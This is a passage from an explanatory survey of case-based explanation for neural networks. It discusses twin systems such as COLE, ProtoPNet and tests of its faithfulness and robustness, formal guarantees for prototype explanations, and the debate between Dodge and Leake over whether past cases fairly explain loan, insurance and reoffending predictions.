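The averages hide large differences between datasets. On Connect Four, agreement rose from 0.812 with equal features to a perfect score with COLE, while Nugent and Cunningham's method reached only 0.834. On census data, equal features already scored 0.987, and the best result was 0.991. Surprisingly, Nugent and Cunningham's method, which tailors its weights to each query, did worse on average than methods that use one set of weights for all queries. Kenny and Keane had rebuilt it using code from LIME, a later program, so the original might have scored differently.

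The gain was greater for images. In five tests on pictures of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles, average agreement rose from 0.849 to 0.996. The comparison program in these tests matched images by activations, which measure how strongly each abstract feature responds to an image. Contributions also take into account how much the predicted class depends on each feature. The largest network, with 572 layers, had the lowest agreement on activations (0.705), and COLE raised it to 0.984.

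### What agreement leaves open

*Twin Systems for DeepCBR* (2021) treats this mimicry as credible evidence that the nearest-neighbour program has captured how the network makes decisions. But the agreement score compares only the answers, and two systems can give the same answers for different reasons.

High agreement is also partly built into COLE. It estimates contributions to the class that the network has already predicted, so its input strongly indicates the answer it has to match. Even when a network has a single output, the contributions add up to roughly the score that decides the answer. The other methods in the table search the original features, which indicate the network's answer much less strongly.

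An extreme version of COLE could discard all the contributions and keep only a code for the predicted class. Every training image that the network classifies as a zero would then get the same code. Given a new image classified as a zero, the program would pick one of those training images at random and answer "zero". If the misclassified training cases were removed, the twins would agree every time, even though the retrieved image was chosen only for its class. COLE keeps far more information, and the cases it retrieves often look sensible. But even perfect agreement between the twins can't establish that a retrieved case resembles the query in the ways that affected the network's prediction.

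Removing the misclassified cases also raises agreement. Kenny and Keane repeated the tests with those cases left in and found lower agreement but much the same ranking of the methods. This supports their choice, since they wanted to measure the ranking. A user might still want to see the removed cases, because the network's error on a similar training image is a good reason to doubt its answer now.

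A more direct test of the displayed case would be to delete it, retrain the network and check whether the prediction changed. With tens of thousands of training cases, it usually wouldn't, because the network would learn much the same thing from the others. The displayed case is therefore best understood as a training case that the network handles in a similar way, not as the cause of the prediction. Kenny and Keane describe twin systems as much closer to justification than to transparency. Jonathan Dodge's more general argument against explaining decisions with cases is also based on the gap between what the network did and what the user sees.

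The gap largely disappears if the nearest-neighbour program makes the prediction itself. *Obtaining Example-based Explanations From Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses a network only to convert each case into a list of abstract features. A nearest-neighbour program compares the lists and predicts from the closest cases, so the cases it displays are the ones that determined the answer. The user still can't see why the network placed two cases close together. ProtoPNet instead builds the comparison into the network. Kenny and Keane wanted to leave existing networks unchanged, partly because networks with built-in comparisons were harder to train and less accurate at the time.

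### A six that the network reads as a zero

In the best-known example of a twin system, the network classified a handwritten 6 as a 0. To explain why, COLE retrieved three training images that were labelled 0 but looked like a 6. Keane and Kenny (2019) argue in *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* that the mistake is reasonable given the network's training data.

Such an explanation could help a developer, who might check the labels or add more examples of both digits. Its effect on other users is less clear. COLE looks for training cases that the network treats like the query, so when the network is wrong, the cases usually support the wrong answer. A person who sees three zeros that resemble a 6 may understand the mistake or start to believe that the 6 really is a 0.

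*Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (Kenny, Ford and colleagues, 2021) reports three studies in which participants judged whether a network's classifications of handwritten digits were correct and reasonable, with or without examples from its twin. They also rated the system as a whole, including how much they trusted it. The network's error rate varied between 3% and 60%.

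The examples affected only how people judged errors. People who saw them considered the wrong classifications less incorrect, but trusted the system no more than people who saw none. Trust depended on the number of errors and began to fall at error rates as low as 3%. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) describes two experiments of this kind with 349 people, who trusted the network less, and considered it less correct and less reasonable, as its error rate rose above 4%.

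The result for trust is reassuring, because it suggests that people who can see the errors will still recognize a bad record when they are shown a few well-chosen examples. The result for individual errors is more worrying. When the network reads a 6 as a 0, people who rate its answer as more correct have become less accurate judges of it. They may have meant only that the mistake was understandable, but they rated reasonableness separately from correctness.

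Digits are also unusually easy for people to check, because anyone can recognize a 6, whatever the network's answer and whatever examples appear beside it. A patient who sees three similar X-rays cannot check the answer this way and may be easier to mislead. Ford and Keane (2022) point out that very few studies consider how a user's knowledge of the domain changes the effect of an explanation, although expertise matters in most high-stakes decisions.

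### Pointing to the relevant part of an image

Two photographs can resemble each other in many ways, and a user who sees a whole training image has to guess which of them matters. Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023), in *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, add a box around the relevant part of each image. Their main method works as follows:

1. It finds the region of the new image that contributes most to the network's answer.
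2. It retrieves the 50 nearest training images.
3. It searches them for the region that the network represents most similarly, ignoring any region that did little to determine how the network classified its own image.
4. It shows the user both images, with a box around each region.

In one example, a network classified a zebra as a fence. The highlighted parts were blue background and grass, which suggests that the network had learned to associate this scenery with fences. A picture of a fence without the highlighting would hardly explain the mistake. A developer could look for the same problem in other pictures.

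The 2023 paper also tested whether the highlighted regions mattered to the network, which comes closer to measuring faithfulness than agreement does. In one test, the researchers hid regions of the training images, trained the network further on the altered images and measured its accuracy on new ones. On pictures of birds, accuracy was 62% when they hid random regions and 46% when they hid regions that a variant of their method identified as important. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the figures were 68% and 66%. The network therefore depended more on the chosen regions than on random ones, though only slightly on ImageNet. The researchers advise some caution about tests that involve retraining.

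They describe the matching region as the place where the network "learned" the feature, but the test shows only that regions of this kind affect what the network learns, not that it learned the feature from the particular image displayed.

In the user study, 163 people rated how correct the network's labels were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw 24 misclassified photographs, 12 with boxes and 12 without, and 8 correctly classified ones to check attention. Every photograph came with a training image as an explanation.

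The boxes made little difference to most of the ratings. The main effect Kenny and colleagues report involves photographs with more than one plausible label. One showed a pie decorated with lemons, which the network had labelled "lemon". There were seven such photographs, split between two sets. The four in the second set had an average rating of 2.83 without boxes and 3.04 with them.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that highlighting helps people judge ambiguous classifications. That is reasonable for the pie, since the photograph does contain a lemon and the box shows where it is. But the evidence is thin. The researchers identified the ambiguous photographs after collecting the ratings, and they used a test that counts only a difference in the expected direction (p = 0.036). A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would give about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.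 They also report a significant difference between the two sets of photographs with boxes, but the sets contained different photographs, and people rated the second set as more correct in general.

The study did not measure whether boxes help people catch mistakes. All 24 classifications were wrong by the official labels, so any rise in the ratings was a move away from the official answer. To find out whether the boxes inform people or only persuade them, an experiment would need to compare the boxes' effect on right and wrong labels that are equally ambiguous.

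### Twenty years of twins and few tests on people

In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) searched for earlier systems of this kind. They checked 1,102 search results, selected 379 papers for a closer look and read 90 in full. Only 34 of the 90 described true twin systems, and together they covered 21 distinct systems. Fewer than five papers had adequately tested with users whether cases made a model easier to interpret.

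The shortage is real, but "fewer than five out of 1,102" exaggerates it, because most of the 1,102 results had nothing to do with twin systems and the researchers ruled them out early. Four papers would be about 4% of the 90 they read in full, or 12% of the 34 on twin systems if all four were among them.

The survey also found that researchers kept reinventing the idea. The first true twins appeared in 1999, when a South Korean group paired networks with nearest-neighbour programs and compared several ways of weighting features. In the same year, Rich Caruana and colleagues in Los Angeles independently proposed explaining a network's predictions of pneumonia deaths with past patients who produced similar activity inside the network. Nugent and Cunningham did not cite the Korean work, and according to Keane and Kenny, few later papers on local linear models cited Nugent and Cunningham.

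In *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, published after the survey, Bayrak and Bach describe a twin that retrieves cases that contrast with the prediction as well as cases that support it. This could correct COLE's tendency to show only cases that support the network's prediction, but participants in the 2023 blood-alcohol experiment gave their lowest ratings to a display with an opposing case.

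Evidence about users has grown more slowly. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* (2025) reports that most studies of AI decision support have tested explanations that show how important each feature was. It is still unclear whether even these explanations make people's decisions more accurate or stop them from relying on AI too much.

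## ProtoPNet: an image classifier that compares with training examples

A twin system looks for cases after its network has answered, so the cases it shows may not have influenced the answer. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) describe ProtoPNet (prototypical part network), which must compare a new image with training images to classify it. They tested it mainly on photographs of 200 bird species. Cynthia Rudin, the critic of black-box models, is one of its designers.

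ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with parts of training images. It might classify a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because its head resembles the head in one training photograph and its wing resembles the wing in another.

### From patches to a species

The network classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional network, the usual kind for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 patches. It describes each patch with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
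2. The network measures the distance between each of these 49 vectors and each of its prototypes. A prototype is the vector of one patch from a training photograph. Each species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 in total.
3. It converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps the highest score for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the answer.

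The formula for the third step is:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here d is the distance between the patch and the prototype, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when d is zero. The score falls as d grows.

Suppose a much smaller network classifies birds only as woodpeckers or jays and has two prototypes for each class. Suppose also that ε is 0.0001 and that each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the other.

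| Prototype | Squared distance to the closest patch | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Woodpecker head | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| Woodpecker wing | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Jay head | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Jay wing | 0.05 | 3.0 |

The total is 5.7 for woodpecker and 5.4 for jay, so the network classifies the bird as a woodpecker. The user sees the bird's head beside the training photograph of a woodpecker's head, with a box around each and the score of 4.6. Someone who saw only that match would probably not guess how close the two totals were.

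Training has three stages. First, the network learns its vectors and prototypes together. This stage favours correct answers, pulls some patch of each image towards a prototype of the same species, and pushes patches away from the prototypes of other species. Next, the program replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from a training image of the same species, so that each prototype has a picture people can look at. Finally, it adjusts the weights, which start at 1 for a prototype's own species and −0.5 for the others. It moves the negative weights towards 0, so that the answer depends less on which species the bird does not resemble.

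ProtoPNet loses little accuracy by making these comparisons. Chen and colleagues built it on six existing networks, and it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary version of each network. On two of the six, it was more accurate. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped photographs of birds, but a user would have three times as many prototypes to look through.

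### What remains of the 1994 cycle

ProtoPNet performs only part of Aamodt and Plaza's cycle. It retrieves in the sense that it compares the query with everything it has stored. Its version of reuse is a weighted vote among species labels, with no adaptation. It has no revise step, and it retains nothing after training, so its 2,000 prototypes stay the same until a developer trains it again.

A prototype also contains much less than a typical case, because it is only a labelled vector for a fragment of an image. Each exemplar in PROTOS described a whole patient, and PROTOS could explain why two different features matched.

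ProtoPNet's advantage is that its explanations are faithful, because the scores it shows are the ones it added up to classify the image. But this is true only of the last steps of the calculation. The convolutional network that produces the vectors is as hard to interpret as any other, so a user can see that two patches have similar vectors but not why. Boxes around two heads don't show whether the match depends on colour, shape or something else. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) therefore adds a second method to explain ProtoPNet's learned prototypes.

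### A head on a stomach

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that the display makes sense only if patches the network scores as similar also look similar to people, and vice versa. They tested both directions on bird photographs.

The first test added noise to photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly. The noise was too faint for people to see, changing no pixel by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and was designed to move a match to a different part of the image. In one example, the network had matched the bird's head with a prototype of a head. With the noise added, it matched the same prototype with the bird's stomach and gave the match a higher score. The network still named the right species, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the mismatch.

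They repeated this on 200 photographs for each of two networks, trying to move each of the five highest-scoring prototypes. They succeeded with at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs for the first network and 93% for the second. Training the networks on deliberately altered images reduced these figures to 34% and 27%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 76% to 56% for the first network and from 80% to 59% for the second.

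In the second test, Hoffmann and colleagues applied JPEG compression, which makes image files smaller and leaves faint traces, to the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species. Three networks trained on this mixture were 80% to 82% accurate on test photographs with the same pattern of compression, but only 45% to 50% accurate on the originals. Scores for the best-matching prototypes also dropped sharply without the compression, although the two versions of a photograph looked almost the same to people. The networks had learned to use the compression as a clue to the species, but a user would have seen a head matched with a head and had no reason to suspect this.

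The second result is more worrying for ordinary use, because nobody has to tamper with an image. A hospital could create the same problem by collecting most of its scans of one disease from one machine. The remedy was also easier to apply in this test. When the researchers compressed a random half of the images during training, accuracy was between 74% and 78% whether or not the test photographs were compressed, and the scores became steadier, though not fully stable.

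### Can people follow the comparisons?

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested ProtoPNet's explanations on people recruited online, with 50 participants in each study. They hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. After pilot studies, they also left out most of the technical detail and focused on the matches between patches and prototypes.

In one study, participants saw a prediction with its matches and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. If half of the predictions were wrong, people accepting at these rates would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The matches gave participants some information, but also made wrong answers look convincing.

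In another study, participants saw a photograph that the network had classified correctly and four possible answers, each with its own matches, and had to choose the right answer. They succeeded 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. A different group did the same task with GradCAM, which only highlights the important regions of the photograph, and scored 71.2%. Showing past examples was no advantage here, perhaps because ten matches per answer are a lot to compare.

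Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar the matched patches were, and found no significant relationship between people's ratings and the network's scores. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) studied this mismatch on a larger scale in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They compared several prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. Participants judged whether a prototype showed a relevant part of its subject, whether it resembled the patch the network had matched with it, and which class the network had chosen.

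| Network | Prototype was acceptable | Matched patches looked alike | People identified the network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because the display gave the class number of every prototype and participants could often find the answer by seeing which number came up most. Davoodi and colleagues also used only images for which the network gave the same answer with just its ten highest-scoring prototypes. The 96% result shows that people can follow the final vote, which they can do without seeing any resemblance between the patches. ProtoPool did badly because its prototypes belong to several classes at once.

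Although the similarity figures may be slightly too low, no network reached 50%. Participants judged two matches at a time, and while they could accept both, they may have rejected a reasonable match because the one beside it was better.

A prototype network can be accurate without close matches, because it only has to give the right species a higher total than the others. Davoodi and colleagues found that TesNet could reach about 88% accuracy on the seven animal classes with a single prototype for each, even though the matched patches had very little in common.

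### When the top prototypes don't settle the answer

ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for birds, but its explanation usually shows about ten. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether the prototypes on the screen are enough to determine the answer. Their definition of a sufficient explanation is strict:

for every image x: if x fits E, then class(x) = class(v)

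Here v is the image that the network has classified, and E is the explanation, a set of facts about how v's patches compare with the prototypes. An image fits E if the same facts are true of it. E is sufficient if the network gives every possible image that fits E the same class as v. A sufficient explanation is minimal if removing any fact from it would make it insufficient.

A network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins illustrates the problem. The first photograph in the table is the one to explain, and the second is a counterexample.

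| Prototype | Score in photograph 1 | Score in photograph 2 | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 3 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 2 | 2 | 0 | 15 |
| **Total for emperor** | **47** | **137** | | |
| **Total for royal** | **115** | **115** | | |

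If ProtoPNet showed only the top prototype, it would explain the first answer with the royal beak and its score of 8. The user could also infer that no other prototype scored above 8. Both facts are also true of the second photograph, which the network classifies as an emperor penguin.

Soria and colleagues find a sufficient explanation by adding prototypes in order of their scores. After each addition, the program tests the current answer against the worst case, in which every prototype outside the explanation has whichever score would most help a rival class, from zero up to the lowest score in the explanation. If no rival class can beat the current answer, the program stops.

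For the first penguin, two prototypes are enough to guarantee the classification. The two highest scores are 8 for the royal beak and 3 for the yellow neck patch, so each of the other three prototypes can score at most 3. In the worst case, the emperor beak and the black back each score 3 and the crests score 0. The totals are then 81 for emperor and 95 for royal, so the classification is still royal. The neck patch is evidence for the wrong species, but it belongs in the explanation because its score limits the remaining scores.

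Two other methods use distances between individual patches and prototypes. The first uses the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle can be longer than the other two added together. If a patch is 1 unit from a head prototype, and that prototype is 5 units from a wing prototype, the patch must be between 4 and 6 units from the wing prototype. One measured distance therefore limits many other scores. The second method treats each distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. The patch must lie where the spheres meet, and the program encloses that region in a smaller sphere. Both methods end by removing any measurement that the guarantee doesn't need.

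### How many prototypes a guarantee needs

Soria and colleagues trained one ProtoPNet on each of seven image datasets, with ten prototypes per class. The table gives the average number of prototypes the first method needed.

| Images | Prototypes in the network | Accuracy | Needed for correct answers | Needed for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 98% | 8.8 | None sampled |
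| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 100 | 83% | 36.9 | 61.9 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 1,000 | 62% | 867.6 | 940.8 |
| Oxford Flowers | 1,020 | 72% | 193.6 | 525.5 |
| Oxford Pet | 370 | 82% | 67.9 | 122.8 |
| Stanford Cars | 1,960 | 90% | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| CUB200 (birds) | 2,000 | 84% | 217.0 | 352.0 |

Only the digits needed fewer than ten prototypes on average. Soria and colleagues conclude that nearly all of ProtoPNet's original explanations are misleading for these networks, but the averages don't quite establish that. Correctly classified cars needed 12.3 on average, so many of those photographs could still need ten or fewer. For birds and flowers, though, the average is far above ten.

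The distance-based methods sometimes gave shorter explanations. On CIFAR-10, the triangle method needed 8.7 measurements on average, while the first method needed 41.4 prototypes. On larger images, the triangle method needed 671 measurements for a correctly classified bird and 98,000 for a misclassified one, which is every pairing of 49 patches with 2,000 prototypes. The sphere method exceeded its two-day time limit on several of the larger sets.

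Davoodi and colleagues found that ProtoPNet gave the same answer for most bird photographs with only its top ten prototypes. Their results seem to conflict with these because the two tests treat the remaining prototypes differently. Davoodi and colleagues removed them, whereas Soria and colleagues let them take the worst scores that the explanation allows. The top ten prototypes can therefore produce an answer on their own without guaranteeing it when the other prototypes' scores can vary.

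The guarantee may also be stricter than a user needs, because the program considers every combination of scores within the limits, including some that no real photograph would produce. For example, a bird with a perfect royal beak and two strong emperor features may not exist. Fewer prototypes could be enough to rule out real counterexamples, but finding the number would require knowing which combinations can occur.

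An unusually long explanation might be useful as a warning to check the answer, even if the user doesn't read all of it. On all six sets where the researchers had wrong answers to measure, those answers needed longer explanations than correct ones, and for cars the difference was more than elevenfold.

### Repairs in 2025 and 2026

Some prototypes are poor explanations because they show background. Chen and colleagues suggested pruning them automatically, and *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes doing this after training. *ProtoMask* (2025) uses segmentation, which divides an image into meaningful regions, to guide prototype learning.

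*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) presents a way to split prototypes that mix two visual concepts. The method finds a prototype whose matching patches form separate groups, such as heads and feet. It copies the prototype, then trains the original on one group and the copy on the other while the rest of the network stays fixed. This could make each prototype easier to name, but a user may have more of them to inspect.

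Shin, Bae and colleagues (2026) aim for stability in *PINet*. They train a network to contrast real images with empty inputs, so that its prototypes take uncertainty into account. They report that under noisy conditions, where Hoffmann and colleagues found ProtoPNet weak, the network stays accurate and still locates the right parts of birds and cars.

A change of design can also shorten the guaranteed explanations. Soria, Grastien and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond L₂*, extended their method to networks that measure similarity in other ways. These are the average numbers of prototypes needed for the bird photographs:

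| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes needed |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9% | 314 |
| Gaussian ProtoPNet | 81.4% | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5% | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8% | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7% | 18 |

Soria and colleagues attribute PIP-Net's short explanations to its weights, most of which are zero and none of which are negative. Only a few prototypes can therefore affect each species. The number of prototypes varied between photographs, with a standard deviation of 38, so some birds needed far more than 18. On the flower photographs, PIP-Net's best average was 103 prototypes.

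*PIP-PACA*, a later variant of PIP-Net, tries to correct two remaining faults of prototype networks: they make little use of the image as a whole, and their prototypes are poorly organised. PIP-Net is further from case-based reasoning than ProtoPNet because its prototypes are less closely tied to past examples. Each PIP-Net prototype is one position in the vector that describes an image patch, whereas a ProtoPNet prototype is the stored vector of a particular training patch.

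## Insurance, loan and reoffending decisions: the argument against explaining with cases

Unlike most people in the earlier experiments, someone who applies for a loan or faces a bail hearing has a stake in the prediction. European law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions that affect them. In two studies of loan, bail and similar decisions, people tended to judge explanations that used past cases less fair than other explanations, although a similar case seems an easy way to provide that information. Jonathan Dodge, who led one of the studies, later argued that developers should largely stop explaining systems with cases, and David Leake, who had recommended such explanations since the 1990s, replied to his argument.

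### Sarah and Claire

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, wrote scenarios in which a computer gives someone bad news. In one, a car insurer's program predicts how likely Sarah is to have an accident and refuses her its cheapest premium. The researchers compared four styles of explanation:

- Input influence: how strongly each fact about Sarah counted for or against her.
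- Sensitivity: how much each fact would have to change to alter the decision.
- Demographic: what happened to other people in the same categories, such as her age group.
- Case-based: the most similar past customer, whose name was Claire.

| | Sarah | Claire |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 35 | 38 |
| Years of driving | 17 | 18 |
| Miles per month | 800 | 850 |
| Speeding | About once every two months | Occasionally |
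| Driving at night | 20% | 25% |
| Accidents | One, not her fault | One in the following year |

Claire's accident is a poor reason to expect one from Sarah, because Claire drove farther and more often at night. The explanation also leaves out whether Claire was at fault.

In the main online experiment, 325 people judged 12 decisions each. Each participant saw one style of explanation throughout, or no explanation. The style significantly affected only how appropriate the factors seemed and, for loans, how fair the process seemed.

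Another 65 people saw all four explanation styles side by side, as if four lenders or insurers had turned down the same applicant. The style now affected how people rated the process and the factors for both loans and insurance. For loans, it also affected whether they thought the applicant deserved the outcome. Case-based explanations scored consistently lower than sensitivity explanations and occasionally lower than the other two styles.

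Binns and colleagues suggest that people get used to a style of explanation when they see no other, and notice its faults when they can compare it with others. The type of decision probably mattered too, because every scenario ended in a refusal. A sensitivity explanation shows the applicant what would have changed the decision, whereas Sarah can't act on a description of Claire's accident. One of 19 people who talked through the scenarios in a laboratory approved of a loan refusal because it came with alternatives, such as earning £2,000 more.

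The laboratory participants also questioned the evidence. One didn't know how many past customers the decision relied on. Another objected that one employee's failure after a promotion did not mean the next would fail, since something else could have caused the failure. These are sensible objections to a single case, but the researchers had written the explanations themselves, so a real system might have found a better case.

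### Ten people identical to Iliana

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) generated the same four styles of explanation from a working model. The model was about 67% accurate and used the COMPAS records to predict whether a defendant would reoffend, based on race, age, type of charge, previous convictions and juvenile convictions.

It sorted each feature into a few categories, which allow only 200 combinations for the 4,222 people in the training data. Many defendants had exact matches, so the case-based explanation could give a count instead of describing one person. For a defendant called Iliana, the explanation was that the training data contained 10 identical individuals, 6 of whom reoffended.

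Sometimes the count contradicted the prediction. For 16% of the test data, fewer than half of the identical individuals had the outcome that the model predicted. For 24%, the share was between 45% and 55%, which is hardly a reason to believe either answer. (The two groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added.)

Contradictions arise because the model doesn't count identical people. It is a logistic regression, so it adds up effects that it estimated from everyone in the training data. Suppose that 4 of 10 people identical to a defendant reoffended. The model may still predict reoffending, because youth and previous convictions go with reoffending among thousands of others. It may even be right to do so, since 10 people are a small sample. The usual measure of uncertainty for a proportion p among n people is:

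standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A count of 4 out of 10 has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the true reoffending rate for such people could easily be above 50%. The count is weak evidence against the prediction, but a defendant who read it beneath the words "likely to reoffend" would reasonably think that it disproved the prediction.

In the experiment, 160 people recruited online each rated the fairness of six predictions on a scale from 1 to 7. Each person saw one style of explanation. Predictions explained with cases scored lower than those explained with input influence (p = 0.06) or demographics (p = 0.08), but neither difference was significant. Both differences appeared only after the researchers allowed for participants' existing views on machine learning and on the use of race.

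The choice of predictions also put case-based explanations at a disadvantage. Dodge and colleagues wanted to know whether people would notice racial discrimination, so two of each participant's six predictions were about people for whom changing race alone could reverse the prediction. The test data contained only 23 such people and 992 others. All 23 were close to the boundary between outcomes, where identical individuals tend to split evenly and a count of them looks least convincing.

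A low fairness rating may be the right response to a prediction that depends on race. An explanation style that made every prediction seem fair would have earned higher ratings but been less useful for finding discrimination. Participants rated the race-dependent predictions as less fair, and the gap was widest with the two styles that explain an individual decision, sensitivity and cases. The gap was wider with cases than with input influence, but this difference was again only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

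### Do people dislike cases?

In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) gives four reasons to avoid case-based explanations unless the system is a nearest-neighbour model or something similar. The first is that users seem to dislike them. Besides the two fairness studies, Dodge cites the insulin experiments by van der Waa and colleagues and concludes that examples had essentially no effect except to mislead.

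That reading is too harsh. Examples made people follow bad advice as well as good, but the people who saw them also had the largest improvement in correct decisions. The improvement was not statistically significant, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Leake (2022), in *Case-Based Explanation*, replies that other studies, including the 2003 blood-alcohol experiment, have favoured cases, and that Claire was a bad test. Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions, but accidents are partly a matter of chance. If the method doesn't suit a domain, Leake argues, there is no reason to expect its explanations to work there either. Cases should do better in a more predictable domain such as valuing houses. Leake also takes seriously the participants' doubts about the number of past customers, because users need some assurance that the case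 base covers problems like theirs.

Leake is right about Claire. Suppose an insurer has records of 100 drivers very similar to Sarah, and 10 of them had an accident the next year. The insurer could cite one of the 10 to refuse her the cheap premium or one of the other 90 to grant it. Both cases would be real, but neither would show that her risk is about 10%. A count of the accidents among similar drivers would show this, which is why the explanation for Iliana, despite its contradictions, is better than the one for Sarah.

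But if cases explain well only where outcomes are regular, they are unsuitable for many of the decisions that people most want explained. Loan repayment and reoffending also depend partly on chance, as the many conflicts in the COMPAS records suggest.

Dodge's claim about users is also too broad. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, cite a study by Jeyakumar and colleagues in which people strongly preferred examples to highlighted features across several kinds of data, as long as the examples looked similar. The evidence that people dislike examples comes mainly from those who judged the fairness of decisions about others, and it was clearest when they could compare the examples with a more useful explanation.

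### What distance leaves out

Dodge's second argument is that cases depend on distance, which may mean little. The same distance can separate two people with the same outcome in one region and cross the boundary in another, as it did among the drinkers. Missing features make matters worse. In this invented example, an insurer records how much people drive at night but not how often they use a phone at the wheel, both on a scale from 0 to 10:

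| | Night driving | Phone use | Distance using both | Distance using night driving only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New customer | 2 | 2 | | |
| Past customer A | 3 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Past customer B | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Past customer C | 2 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

C is the least similar of the three when both features count, but the insurer's program would treat it as a perfect match. Dodge contrasts such domains with chess, where the record of a position is complete. Missing features weaken every style of explanation, but Dodge expects them to weaken case-based explanations most, because these rely on distance.

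Leake accepts that features may be missing and that a given distance can mean different things in different places, but replies that researchers have found good ways to represent cases in many domains and that a program can explain its similarity measure. Explaining the measure helps if it is crude, but a program can't explain the relevance of phone use if nobody recorded it.

However, the missing feature also harms the prediction. If phone use causes accidents, a model that lacks it will misjudge the new customer whether the insurer explains the answer with C, with a list of weights or not at all. A case may make the gap easier to notice. The laboratory participant who wondered what else had affected the failed employee was asking about missing features, and a list of weights might not have prompted the question. Dodge's second argument is therefore a good reason to distrust predictions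 from incomplete records, but a weaker reason to explain them without cases.

### Weak evidence for a strong claim

In the third argument, Dodge says that a person checking whether a system is fit for use needs strong evidence, and that one agreeing example is close to the fallacy of proof by example. Self-refuting explanations are worse, for example when most identical individuals contradict the prediction. Dodge attributes them to a lack of soundness. An explanation is sound if everything it conveys about the system is true, and a case implies that the system compared the query with past cases. According to Dodge, this is true only of nearest-neighbour models and their close relatives. Few developers use these models. A 2021 survey by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, had no separate category for them, and only 3.3% of answers fell under "other".

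Leake agrees that a case proves nothing but describes three things it can do:

- If the domain is regular and the past case is accurate, it gives some assurance that the answer is right, though not about how the system reached it.
- If users know the domain, or the program explains why it retrieved the case, they can assess the answer for themselves.
- If the search for cases uses the same factors as the black box, as in a twin system, the case also explains something about the black box's reasoning.

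Part of this dispute is over the meaning of "justification". Dodge distinguishes description from justification with the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly robbed banks because "that's where the money is". To justify the robbery, Sutton would have to show why it was good to want to rob a bank. By that standard, no past case justifies a prediction. For Kofod-Petersen and colleagues, however, a justification only has to give a reason to think the answer is right. The sale price of a similar house next door is such a reason for a valuation, whatever method produced the valuation.

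Proof is also too high a standard. The explanations Dodge prefers, such as sensitivity and input influence, describe the model more directly, but they don't prove that its prediction about Iliana is correct.

The point about soundness is stronger, though it depends on what the display implies. Claire's story began with the statement that the insurer had based its decision on thousands of similar cases. If the insurer had used a neural network, a customer could easily misunderstand how it worked. The insurer could avoid this by stating that a statistical model made the decision and that Claire's record is separate evidence. The category "nearest-neighbour models and their close relatives" must also be fairly broad. It should include programs that follow Aamodt and Plaza's cycle, the argument-based classifier that assessed Bob's rent and at least the final steps of ProtoPNet.

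Self-refuting explanations can be useful, though Leake's paper does not discuss them. If most people identical to a defendant did not reoffend, a judge ought to know that before relying on the prediction. A program that searched only for cases that agree with its answer would show the judge one of the 4 people who reoffended and leave out the 6 who did not.

### Access and privacy

Dodge's last argument is a practical one, that the explainer needs access to the training data and permission to show it. Access is easiest when the data are in a table, and much harder with the vast amount of text used to train OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Permission is a problem whenever the records are private. Dodge asks whether Alice, after a robot botches her delivery, should be able to see information about other people's deliveries.

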